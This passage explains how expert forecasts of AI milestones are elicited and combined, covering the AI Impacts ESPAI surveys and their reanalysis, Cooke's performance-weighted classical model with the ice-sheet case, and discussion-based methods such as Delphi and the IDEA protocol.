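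The margin of error in ESPAI's charts is easy to misread as the spread of opinion. The band around the average curve was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues point out that respondents' opinions had not converged. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

The formula also shows why changes between surveys are more reliable than any single date, because a shared error that stays the same drops out when the analyst subtracts one date from the other. Among people who got fixed-probabilities questions, the date for FAOL moved about 38 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 62 years. Of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. But the release of ChatGPT could have changed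 the shared error by making the whole field too cautious or too excitable, so a repeated survey can detect a change in opinion without showing whether the forecasts became more accurate.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### From three answers to one curve

The headline year of 2047 for HLMI comes from a calculation with several steps. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, whichever kind of question they got. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a family of smooth curves for waiting times, with a shape *k* and a scale θ, in which the probability of arrival within *t* years is

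F(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*/θ) d*x* / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*).

Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The fitting procedure picks the *k* and θ that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the three stated probabilities and the curve. For example, someone might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which are the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those years.

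Finally, AI Impacts averages everyone's curves by taking the mean of the individual probabilities for each year. The headline forecast is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. The two kinds of question get nearly equal weight because random assignment put 875 people in one group and 837 in the other.

Averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging dates. Suppose Elena's and Farid's forecasts are both exponential distributions (gamma distributions with *k* = 1), with medians of 10 and 100 years respectively. The probability of arrival within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/10) for Elena and 1 − 2^(−*t*/100) for Farid.

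| Years from now | Elena | Farid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% at about 26 years, while the average of the two medians is 55. Elena's curve rises steeply in the early decades, while Farid's has hardly risen, so hers largely determines the first half of the average. Farid's determines the rest, and the average doesn't reach 90% until about year 232. Someone who thinks either Elena or Farid is right, but has no idea which, should believe the averaged curve. The real data show the same effect on a smaller scale. Answers to the two kinds of question give a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 and 34 years, and the combined curve reaches 50% at 24 years, a little earlier than the midpoint.

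Averaging the dates would not work, because some people answer "never", which AI Impacts enters as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers, the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is 70 years and the mean is about 784,000. Three "nevers" among the roughly 390 people who got that question would be enough to produce such a mean. When the analyst averages probabilities instead, a person who says "never" contributes a zero for every year, and Grace and colleagues found that the exact number they substituted for "never" made no difference.

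### How far the headline depends on the analysis

In December 2024 AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, along with open-source code so that anyone could repeat the calculation with different choices (*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). Earlier analyses had required someone to run pieces of code by hand in an undocumented order.

| Questions included | Individual curves | Combined by | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
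|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL equally | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows use the original method, although the rerun gives a 50% chance of FAOL by 2110 rather than the published 2116. The third row is Adamczewski's preferred version.

The choice of curve matters least. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. Most of the fits are acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15% the curve can match two points and miss the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. This can happen because the fitting procedure penalizes a gap of a few percentage points equally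 near 50% and near 100%. Adamczewski tried a different measure of fit, and also "flexible" curves that pass exactly through all three points, but neither changed the combined result much. He doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that the good fits outnumber the bad ones.

Choosing the median over the mean has a larger effect, mostly on the early and late parts of the curve. If we add a third person, Gina, whose exponential distribution has a median of 40 years, the median curve is hers, because the three curves never cross and hers is in the middle. It reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after about 6, 40 and 133 years, whereas the mean curve reaches them after 3.5, 31 and 192. Adamczewski found that for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations, the median likewise starts out lower than the mean, later overtakes it, and always gives a more confident forecast.

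Adamczewski chose the median because it conveniently gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years, but he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. The mean seems better for someone preparing for early arrival. The median does not reflect how soon the minority with the earliest forecasts expects a milestone, even though much of the early probability comes from that minority. It also behaves oddly when opinion splits into two camps, as it does for FAOL late this century, because it stays near one camp's forecasts until the majority shifts and then moves quickly to the other's.

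The mean has the opposite weakness, in that it gives little weight to well-founded confidence. If two people say 1% and 10%, their mean is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds, which many statisticians favour, would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply it directly because so many individual curves reach 0 or 1, which forces the combined answer to 0 or 1 as well. When he capped the extreme values to avoid this, the results roughly matched the ordinary mean only if he treated everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. Equal averaging of probabilities therefore amounts to distrusting anyone who is more than 90% sure. This is sensible if such people are mostly overconfident, but it loses useful information if some of them have good reason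 to be sure.

The 50% year depends most on which questions the analyst includes. Adamczewski reports that for HLMI and FAOL taken separately, his method and the original give very similar 50% years. Nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 must therefore come from counting the FAOL answers, since none of the researchers had changed their answers. AI Impacts had already acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that its headline wait of 37 years "biasedly" left out FAOL. One reader posted extracts from the reanalysis under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* and offered a bet to people who expected advanced AI much sooner.

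Adamczewski prefers to give a range instead of a single year. He says experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. He also recommends showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Reporting these ranges is more honest than reporting "2047", but less useful to someone who has to choose between acting now and waiting.

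### Averaging two kinds of question

One objection to giving fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions equal weight is that if one kind is more accurate, AI Impacts should use only that kind rather than average its answers with less accurate ones.

This would be correct if anyone knew which it was, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know. Equal weighting limits the error from guessing wrong. The table shows the size of the error, in years, for three possible lengths of time until HLMI.

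| HLMI arrives after | Fixed-probabilities (17 years) | Fixed-years (34 years) | Combined (24 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 | 24 | 14 |
| 25 years | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 years | 33 | 16 | 26 |

The combined forecast is never the worst of the three. It's excellent if the truth lies near the middle, but mediocre if both kinds of question produce forecasts that are wrong in the same direction.

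Adamczewski also argues that, to be consistent, people who object to merging HLMI with FAOL because the answers differ so much should object to merging the two kinds of question, yet the familiar 2047 forecast already comes from merging them. Someone who rejected all such averaging would have four separate forecasts and no agreed way to choose among them.

But despite these arguments, equal weighting is partly arbitrary, because the weights depend on how many versions of the question AI Impacts wrote. If it had added a third version that produced still later dates and split the respondents equally among the three, the headline forecast would have moved later without anyone learning anything about AI. Weighting researchers equally makes sense because nobody has shown which of them forecast better, but weighting question formats equally is a stopgap until someone compares the formats on milestones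 that have been reached.

### People who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't take part in the 2023 survey, and a larger sample doesn't correct for their absence. Suppose respondents on average give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and nonrespondents would have given it 40%. The average for everyone invited would then be 41.5%, much closer to the nonrespondents' figure than to the survey's.

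A 15% response rate isn't unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. AI Impacts also points to a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited in a similar way and had a 4% response rate. AI Impacts first offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, then extended the offer to everyone after the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. These comparisons show that the survey was well run for its kind, but surveys with typical response rates can still be biased.

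Checking who replied gives better evidence. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides the shortfalls among industry researchers and highly cited authors, they found that women were about two-thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women made up only around a tenth of either group, so this could not have moved the averages far. AI Impacts says that people who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI dates about 11 years earlier and were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave their background, which implies about 46% of the people invited. Correcting the balance would move the HLMI date earlier by less than a year.

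Few people left after seeing the questions. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and the average question got an answer from 96% of the people who saw it. Another 492 people, 15% of everyone who opened the survey, answered nothing, but they could see at most three pages before they had to respond.

Some people may also have ignored the invitation because of their opinions, which public records can't reveal. A researcher who thinks predictions about AI are silly might delete an email about "the future of AI progress", and might also expect slow progress. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Few used it, and two of twelve gave reasons connected with their views on AI. As a more informative test, AI Impacts suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to take part and using their answers to estimate how much non-response matters.

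## The case for weighting experts by tested performance

AI Impacts gives every researcher the same weight because nobody has shown which of them forecast well. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests this by asking each expert a set of "seed questions" and checking how often the true answers fall where the expert said they would.

This works because data can contradict the quantiles an expert states. Suppose an expert gives 5% and 95% quantiles for ten quantities. If the quantiles are correct, each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, so about one range in ten should miss. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate how likely a worse result would be by chance. An expert with correct quantiles would miss three or more times out of ten about 7% of the time, four or more times 1% of the time, and five or more times 0.2% of the time. Each of these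 figures is a p-value, the probability of getting data at least this far from what a hypothesis predicts if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the expert's quantiles are correct. The name "classical model" comes from the analogy with classical hypothesis testing.

Cooke and his colleagues argue that experts differ enormously in how well calibrated they are. In the magazine *Resources*, Cooke writes that some experts' 90% ranges have less than a 10% chance of containing the truth, while others' are reliable. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, scored 530 experts from 49 studies. Only 140 would have passed a calibration test at the usual 5% level, whereas roughly 500 would have passed if all had been well calibrated.

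### Credentials and calibration

Choosing the experts whom their field respects most would be easier than testing them. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, examined whether this works, using 123 experts at six workshops on subjects such as public health, quarantine and weed ecology. The participants briefly described their careers, then rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do on test questions. They answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed their answers and answered again.

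The participants largely agreed about who the real experts were. Their ratings of one another rose with years of experience (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84) and tracked people's ratings of themselves (0.68 to 0.94), even in groups where most people had never met. But the ratings hardly predicted who would be accurate. After discussion, the correlation between a person's rating and their error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops (negative means better-regarded people did better), and none of these correlations was statistically significant.

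The groups were small and the tests short, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Five of the six correlations suggest that better-regarded people were more accurate, and the average of all six, weighted by group size, is about −0.18. At that size, reputation would account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, too little to base weights on. Burgman and colleagues measured how close people's best guesses came to the truth, which is a different skill from knowing how uncertain to be.

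Studies of calibration also support weighting experts by tested performance. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation*, had a group of reservoir engineers rate one another before testing them, and the peer rankings differed greatly from the test rankings. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which all nine experts had strong professional records, but their p-values on the seed questions ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Colson and Cooke also cite research in which weighting experts by their citations produced combined forecasts with "unacceptably low" statistical accuracy.

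### From nuclear safety to ice sheets

The method grew out of work on nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to standardise the use of expert judgement and found that experts disagreed widely, which left it unclear whose figures to use. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988), in *Calibration and information in expert resolution; a classical approach*, proposed scoring experts against data, and Cooke set out the full theory in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Aspinall lists the reliability of spacecraft propulsion and failures of pipe flanges and fuelling cranes among the early applications. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed the method's first 17 years, during which analysts used it to collect more than 67,000 probability distributions.

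One application had much in common with forecasting when AI research will be automated. By 2018, scientists had only about 25 years of satellite records of the polar ice sheets, their models of melting were unreliable, and coastal planners still needed figures for 2100. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 glaciologists at two workshops, one in Washington and one near London. They gave quantiles for snow accumulation, surface runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea, for each of three ice sheets, at four dates and under two warming scenarios. The glaciologists also answered 16 seed questions about their field.

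Bamber and colleagues chose active researchers on the topic, but these experts' p-values on the seed questions spanned seven orders of magnitude. The main results used only the eight glaciologists with p-values above 0.01. With 5°C of warming, their weighted forecast for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 had a median of 51 cm and a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. With 2°C, the median was 26 cm and the 95% quantile was 81 cm. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a median of 19 cm for a scenario similar to the warmer one. When Bamber and colleagues matched the two definitions of the "likely" range, the upper end of theirs was 94 cm, compared with 35 cm for the Panel's.

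The choice of weights can change such results a lot. In an earlier trial with nine experts and 3°C of warming, equal weights gave a median of 58 cm by 2100, while performance weights, which relied on just two of the experts, gave 31 cm. Nobody can check either figure until 2100, so the argument for 31 cm depends on how well those two experts did on the seed questions and whether that skill carries over to the real question.

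### The procedure

A study begins with its target questions, which are the ones somebody needs answered. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgement suits quantities that people could measure in theory but can't in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. They add that there may be no predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. This is a reason to ask experts when machines could do AI research and to leave out the question of when companies will let them.

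The analyst then looks for seed questions, which should come from the experts' own field. Experts answer general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, no better than anyone else, and their scores on them don't predict how they do in their own subject. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, consider the best seed question to be a prediction that can soon be checked, on the same subject as the target questions. Analysts more often have to use predictions from a neighbouring subject or unpublished data about the past. In the Great Lakes study, the experts estimated fish catches and sport-fishing spending for 2006 before government agencies published the figures. The target questions concerned the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought in foreign species.

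Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 when the workshop lasts a day or more. One or two specialists try out all the questions first and point out anything ambiguous. They can't then serve as experts, because they have seen the seed questions. Bamber and colleagues say a panel needs at least about six people and gains little beyond 20, so it is far smaller than a survey of thousands.

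The experts also need training, since few people are used to thinking in quantiles. The analyst works through practice questions with them and explains the scoring. A common mistake is to give zero as the 5% quantile for something that can't be negative, which implies a 5% chance of an impossible value. The experts may discuss what the questions mean, but each then answers alone, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed and target question.

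Each participant in the ice-sheet workshops spent about six to eight hours answering the questions, compared with 15 minutes for ESPAI. On the second day, Bamber and colleagues showed the participants a provisional combined result and invited them to revise their answers, but few did.

Finally, the analyst scores the experts and combines their distributions. Everyone accepts the rule for doing this before seeing the result, and nobody has to adopt the result as their own opinion. Cooke calls this "rational consensus". The analyst also repeats the calculation, leaving out one expert or one seed question at a time, to see whether the result depends on any one of them.

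### Scoring statistical accuracy

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the quantiles are correct, the true values fall into these bins with probabilities

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

With *N* seed questions, the analyst counts the true values in each bin and divides by *N* to get the observed shares, *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄). The relative information measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

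*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where an empty bin adds nothing. It is zero when *s* equals *p* and grows as they move apart. If the true values fall into the bins independently with probabilities *p*, then for large *N* the quantity 2*N*·*I*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. There are three because the shares add up to 1, so any three of them determine the fourth. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value

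P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N*·*I*(*s*, *p*)).

A score near 1 means the true values fell about where the expert's quantiles implied, and a score near 0 means the values would have been very unlikely to fall where they did if the quantiles were right.

Suppose an analyst asks AI researchers what the best score by any model will be on each of ten benchmarks by a certain date. One of the true scores falls below Expert A's 5% quantile, four fall between it and the median, four fall between the median and the 95% quantile, and one falls above. The counts are (1, 4, 4, 1), which gives

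2*N*·*I* = 20 × [2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89.

A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so Expert A's statistical accuracy is 0.83.

Expert B keeps being surprised by fast progress. Half of the true scores are above B's 95% quantile, where only one in twenty should be, and the counts are (0, 1, 4, 5):

2*N*·*I* = 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05)] ≈ 19.1.

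The probability of exceeding 19.1 is about 0.00026. An expert equally surprised by slow progress, with counts of (5, 4, 1, 0), would get the same score, so the analyst has to look at the counts to see which way an expert tends to be wrong.

Ten questions are enough to tell A from B, but not to rank two fairly good experts. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, says that ten can reveal only gross differences. With ten questions, the expected number of true values in each outer bin is only 0.5, and Hanea and Nane show that the chi-square approximation is poor with so few questions. Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions. If all ten true values had fallen within A's ranges, five above A's medians and five below, the score would have been 0.55.

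Hanea and Nane give an odder example. They start with an expert whose counts are (1, 4, 4, 1) and change four of the expert's medians to equal the true values. Because a true value equal to the median counts as falling below it, the counts become (1, 6, 2, 1) and the score drops to 0.39. They conclude that a gap of this size shouldn't count as evidence that one expert is better calibrated than another. But the classical model makes weights proportional to scores, so the expert with the worse medians would get more than twice the weight. This weakness matters when the scores are all respectable, but is minor when they differ by a factor of thousands.

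Cooke also tests all of a person's answers together because averaging scores over individual questions, as the Brier score does, can hide evidence that the probabilities were wrong. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the coin comes up heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against that probability. Testing the answers together detects this. It also avoids the problem of units. An error of three points may be trivial on one benchmark and huge on another, but the analyst only needs to know which bin each true value fell into.

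### Information and the weights

People can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also measures how concentrated their distributions are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. A distribution spread evenly over this interval stands for knowing nothing beyond the limits. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of the interval that the expert's four bins cover, the information score for that question is

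0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄).

For a benchmark with scores from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give an information score of 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, give about 1.1. The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. It depends partly on the other experts' answers, which help to set the interval, so analysts can't compare information scores between studies.

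Each expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy multiplied by their information score. The table adds an Expert C and assumes information scores for all three experts. Expert B gives the narrowest ranges and has three times Expert A's information score, about the largest difference analysts usually see within a panel.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 0, 4, 5, 1 |
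| 2*N*·*I* | 0.89 | 19.1 | 1.50 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.00026 | 0.68 |
| Information (assumed) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.68 |
| Share of the weight | 42% | 0.04% | 58% |

A and C are both well calibrated, and C gets more weight because C is more specific. A higher information score would barely help B, who would need a score of about 1,900 to match A's weight. Halving the distances between B's quantiles adds at most about 0.6 to the score, so B would have to halve them some 3,000 times without missing any more of the true values. Statistical accuracy can vary by orders of magnitude between experts, while information changes slowly, so an expert can't make up for poor statistical accuracy by being precise. Cooke chose the two measures to have this effect.

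To combine the forecasts, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Suppose A, B and C's answers to a target question imply chances of 20%, 5% and 40% that an automated AI researcher will exist by the end of 2030. Equal weights would give 22%. The performance weights give 32%, because B, who was repeatedly surprised by progress, gets almost no weight.

In an example from Cooke's article in Resources, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 553. Averaging their distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286 and a 90% range of 1 to 4,769, while weighting them by performance gave a median of 230 and a 90% range of 60 to 350. Cooke chose the example to illustrate the method,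 and the question was one of the 14 that determined the weights, so it shows how weighting changes a forecast but is weaker evidence that weighting improves accuracy. Studies that test the weights on questions left out of the scoring provide stronger evidence.

### The cutoff

The weight also includes a cutoff, α. Anyone whose statistical accuracy is below α gets no weight:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α; otherwise 0.

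Without the cutoff, a badly calibrated expert could in principle get any weight they liked by shrinking their ranges to almost nothing, because the information score has no upper limit and even a tiny p-value is greater than zero. No one would get away with extreme narrowing in practice, such as halving a range 3,000 times, but the rule would still reward dishonest answers. The cutoff removes this reward because an expert whose statistical accuracy is below α gets no weight, however narrow their ranges are.

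With the cutoff, the weight is an asymptotically strictly proper score, which means that with enough questions, experts maximize their expected weight only by stating what they believe. If α is 0.05, experts who do this expect to clear the cutoff about 95% of the time, however many questions there are. If they state something else, they expect the gap between *s* and *p* to persist, so they expect 2*N*·*I* to grow with the number of questions and their chance of clearing the cutoff to fall towards zero.

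The proof holds only over a long run of questions. With ten questions, an expert could probably gain a little by making their ranges slightly too narrow, because narrower ranges raise the information score and ten answers would seldom be enough to reveal the problem. The proof also assumes that experts regard the seed questions as independent, which is doubtful when one breakthrough could raise scores on several benchmarks together.

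The theory requires a cutoff but doesn't specify its value. Cooke describes three ways to choose one. The analyst can use a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it low enough to include everyone, or try each expert's score as the cutoff in turn, score each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the best. The last method often gives weight to very few experts. In the ice-sheet study, the best-scoring cutoff was 0.399, which kept two of the glaciologists. Bamber and colleagues preferred 0.01, which kept eight, so that both workshops would be represented. The larger group scored almost as well (0.480 against 0.491) and gave somewhat wider ranges.

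In 15 of 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the optimised weighting gave all the weight to a single expert. They defend this by saying that adding others often just dilutes the best expert's answers. Hanea and Nane point out that experts with no weight still help set the range of possible values, and that the weighted experts' answers usually already reflect what the others know. But ten or so seed questions can't reliably separate the best expert from the second best, so the scores don't seem to justify relying on one person. Using everyone above a conventional cutoff is easier to defend, and in the ice-sheet study it reduced performance only slightly.

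### One weight or a weight for each question

The weights described so far are global, meaning each expert has the same weight on every question. Analysts can also use item weights, which replace an expert's average information score with their score on each question. Suppose Expert C knows a great deal about coding benchmarks and little about robotics. C will presumably give narrow ranges for coding and wide ones for robotics, so item weights will give C more influence on the coding questions. The statistical accuracy score stays the same across questions, because analysts can't calculate it from a single question.

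Item weights may suit a subject as broad as AI research, where someone who knows how experiments run may know little about how researchers choose them, but they help only if experts recognize the limits of their own knowledge. Cooke says there is anecdotal evidence that item weights do better as experts get more training. Item weights gave a better combined score than global weights in 41% of the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane re-ran, so analysts have no general reason to prefer them.

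### What the method does about wording

In a classical-model study, every expert states quantiles, so the study can't have a gap between question formats like the 17-year one between ESPAI's fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Using one format doesn't make the answers right, and AI Impacts could also have used one format by dropping either of its two versions.

The seed questions let the analyst measure the direction and size of the bias for each person. A question that asks for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of a date is a fixed-probabilities question, the kind that produced earlier dates in ESPAI. If this format makes people name dates that are too early, the true dates for the seed questions will fall mostly in the two bins after the median.

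This only works if the seed and target questions have the same form. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities depend on each other, so skill at one kind of task doesn't guarantee skill at another. The benchmark example above asks experts to predict a score on a given date, but forecasts in this field are about when a milestone will be reached. Asking in which month a model will first reach a certain score would be a closer match.

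Quantiles are also awkward for a milestone that may never arrive. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will never do all of a researcher's work cannot give a date for the 95% quantile. An analyst could ask for the date assuming the milestone arrives, and separately for the chance that it does. But the second answer would be a probability, not a set of quantiles, and Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two types in one study.

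The analyst moves weight towards the experts who were less wrong but, despite talk of "calibrating" experts, never adjusts anyone's quantiles, so finding a bias doesn't remove it. If fast progress had surprised every AI researcher as badly as it surprised Expert B, no set of weights could produce a good forecast from their answers. About a fifth of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies had no expert with a statistical accuracy above 0.05. When everyone scores 0.0001 or less, Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice than giving all the weight to the least bad expert. The analyst would at least know that the whole panel had done badly, which can't be learned from a survey without seed questions.

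Weighting experts by tested performance helps least with ambiguous questions. The ice-sheet questionnaire asked about "discharge" and defined it as the flow of ice across the line where a glacier begins to float. Where the ice rests on ground below sea level, some of that flow only replaces seawater and doesn't raise the sea. During the second workshop, Bamber and colleagues realised that the experts might have read the question differently, and asked each of them which quantity they had used. Eighteen had counted only the ice that would raise sea level, and four had counted all of it. One of those four had done so well on the seed questions that this expert's answers carried a large share of the weight.

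The seed questions couldn't have detected this misunderstanding, because they tested whether people knew how uncertain they were, and this person scored well. Bamber and colleagues corrected the answers using the ratio between the two quantities, which they took from an ice-sheet model. Nobody has a ratio for converting the date of an automated coder into the date of an automated AI researcher, or the date for "every task" into the date for "every occupation". An analyst who asks about those milestones would have to settle the definitions in the dry run and then check, as Bamber and colleagues did, which event each person had in mind.

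## The case for structured discussion without performance weights

When Bamber and colleagues asked four glaciologists what they had meant, they found that all four had misread "discharge". Supporters of structured discussion think many errors in expert estimates happen in similar ways, because an expert interpreted the question differently from everyone else or hadn't seen evidence that a colleague knew well. If so, an analyst gains most by asking a clear question, giving everyone the same evidence, letting them argue, and then collecting new estimates in private. The analyst can then weight those estimates equally.

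Equal weights are convenient because the analyst needs no seed questions, and they can also be defended on principle. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, describes critics of performance weights who think stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Discussion should also shrink those differences, because the best-informed people tell the others what they know. Hanea and colleagues disagree with the critics and would use discussion and performance weights together, but much of the evidence for discussion comes from their work.

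### From Delphi to earthquake hazard

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds. Because nobody knows who said what, a famous professor has no more influence than anyone else.

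Delphi originally aimed at consensus, but Hanea and colleagues cite reviews in which answers converged without necessarily becoming more accurate. They think participants need to see one another's reasons as well as the numbers. Experts who never talk also find it hard to agree on what a question means, which may be why one attempt to collect probability distributions by Delphi ran into long delays.

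The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let experts meet for NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear power plants. The study took several years and used several hundred experts to estimate hundreds of quantities, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Panels heard presentations of the evidence, prepared their own analyses and discussed them. Each expert then gave probabilities privately to an analyst, who averaged them with equal weights.

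Studies of earthquake hazard showed how much a panel's procedure matters. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute both used experts to estimate seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and they got very different answers for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), in guidance published in 1997, traced much of the gap to procedure. In the Livermore study, one of five experts on ground motion had used a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' did, and at many sites that model dominated the average.

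SSHAC's remedy was to separate two jobs that experts tend to mix up. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator must weigh all the models, including those of rivals, and say how much support each deserves. In the most elaborate kind of study, a panel of evaluators questions the proponents at a series of workshops. A facilitator is responsible for the combined result, which should represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold. The committee thought a good process justified equal weights, but the facilitator can depart from them if an evaluator keeps arguing for a favorite model.

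### The IDEA protocol step by step

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) fits this kind of exchange into a few weeks. Hanea and colleagues refined it during a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011.

In the first step, each expert studies the background material and answers alone. For a quantity such as a date, the analyst asks four questions in this order:

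1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the limits before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They also choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it, which is meant to reduce the overconfidence seen when an analyst asks for a 90% range.

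The ranges then have different confidence levels, so the analyst has to standardise them before comparing them. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) does this by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, *C* is the stated confidence and *S* the level the analyst wants, the new limits are

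*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* and *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

Suppose Hugo and Ines say when an automated AI researcher will exist, and the analyst wants 80% ranges.

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 2029 | 2034 | 2049 | 60% | 2027 to 2054 |
| Ines | 2030 | 2034 | 2044 | 90% | 2030 to 2043 |

The rule is simple but crude. For a bell-shaped distribution, turning a 60% range into an 80% range means widening it by a factor of about 1.52. The rule widens it by only 1.33, so Hugo's new range is probably too narrow. If he had been only 30% confident, his lower limit would have fallen in 2021, and the analyst would have had to move it up to the present.

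During the discussion, the experts see everyone's first answers. A facilitator asks those with the highest and lowest answers to explain their reasoning, looks for words that people have interpreted differently, and encourages the experts to share sources. They don't have to agree. They then answer again, privately and anonymously, so they can change or keep their answers without embarrassment or conflict.

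Finally, the analyst combines the second answers. IDEA doesn't prescribe a method, but analysts commonly average the standardised limits and best guesses with equal weights. With dates, this is a problem when an expert answers "never", which is why AI Impacts averaged probabilities instead. An analyst who has seed questions can weight the answers with the classical model.

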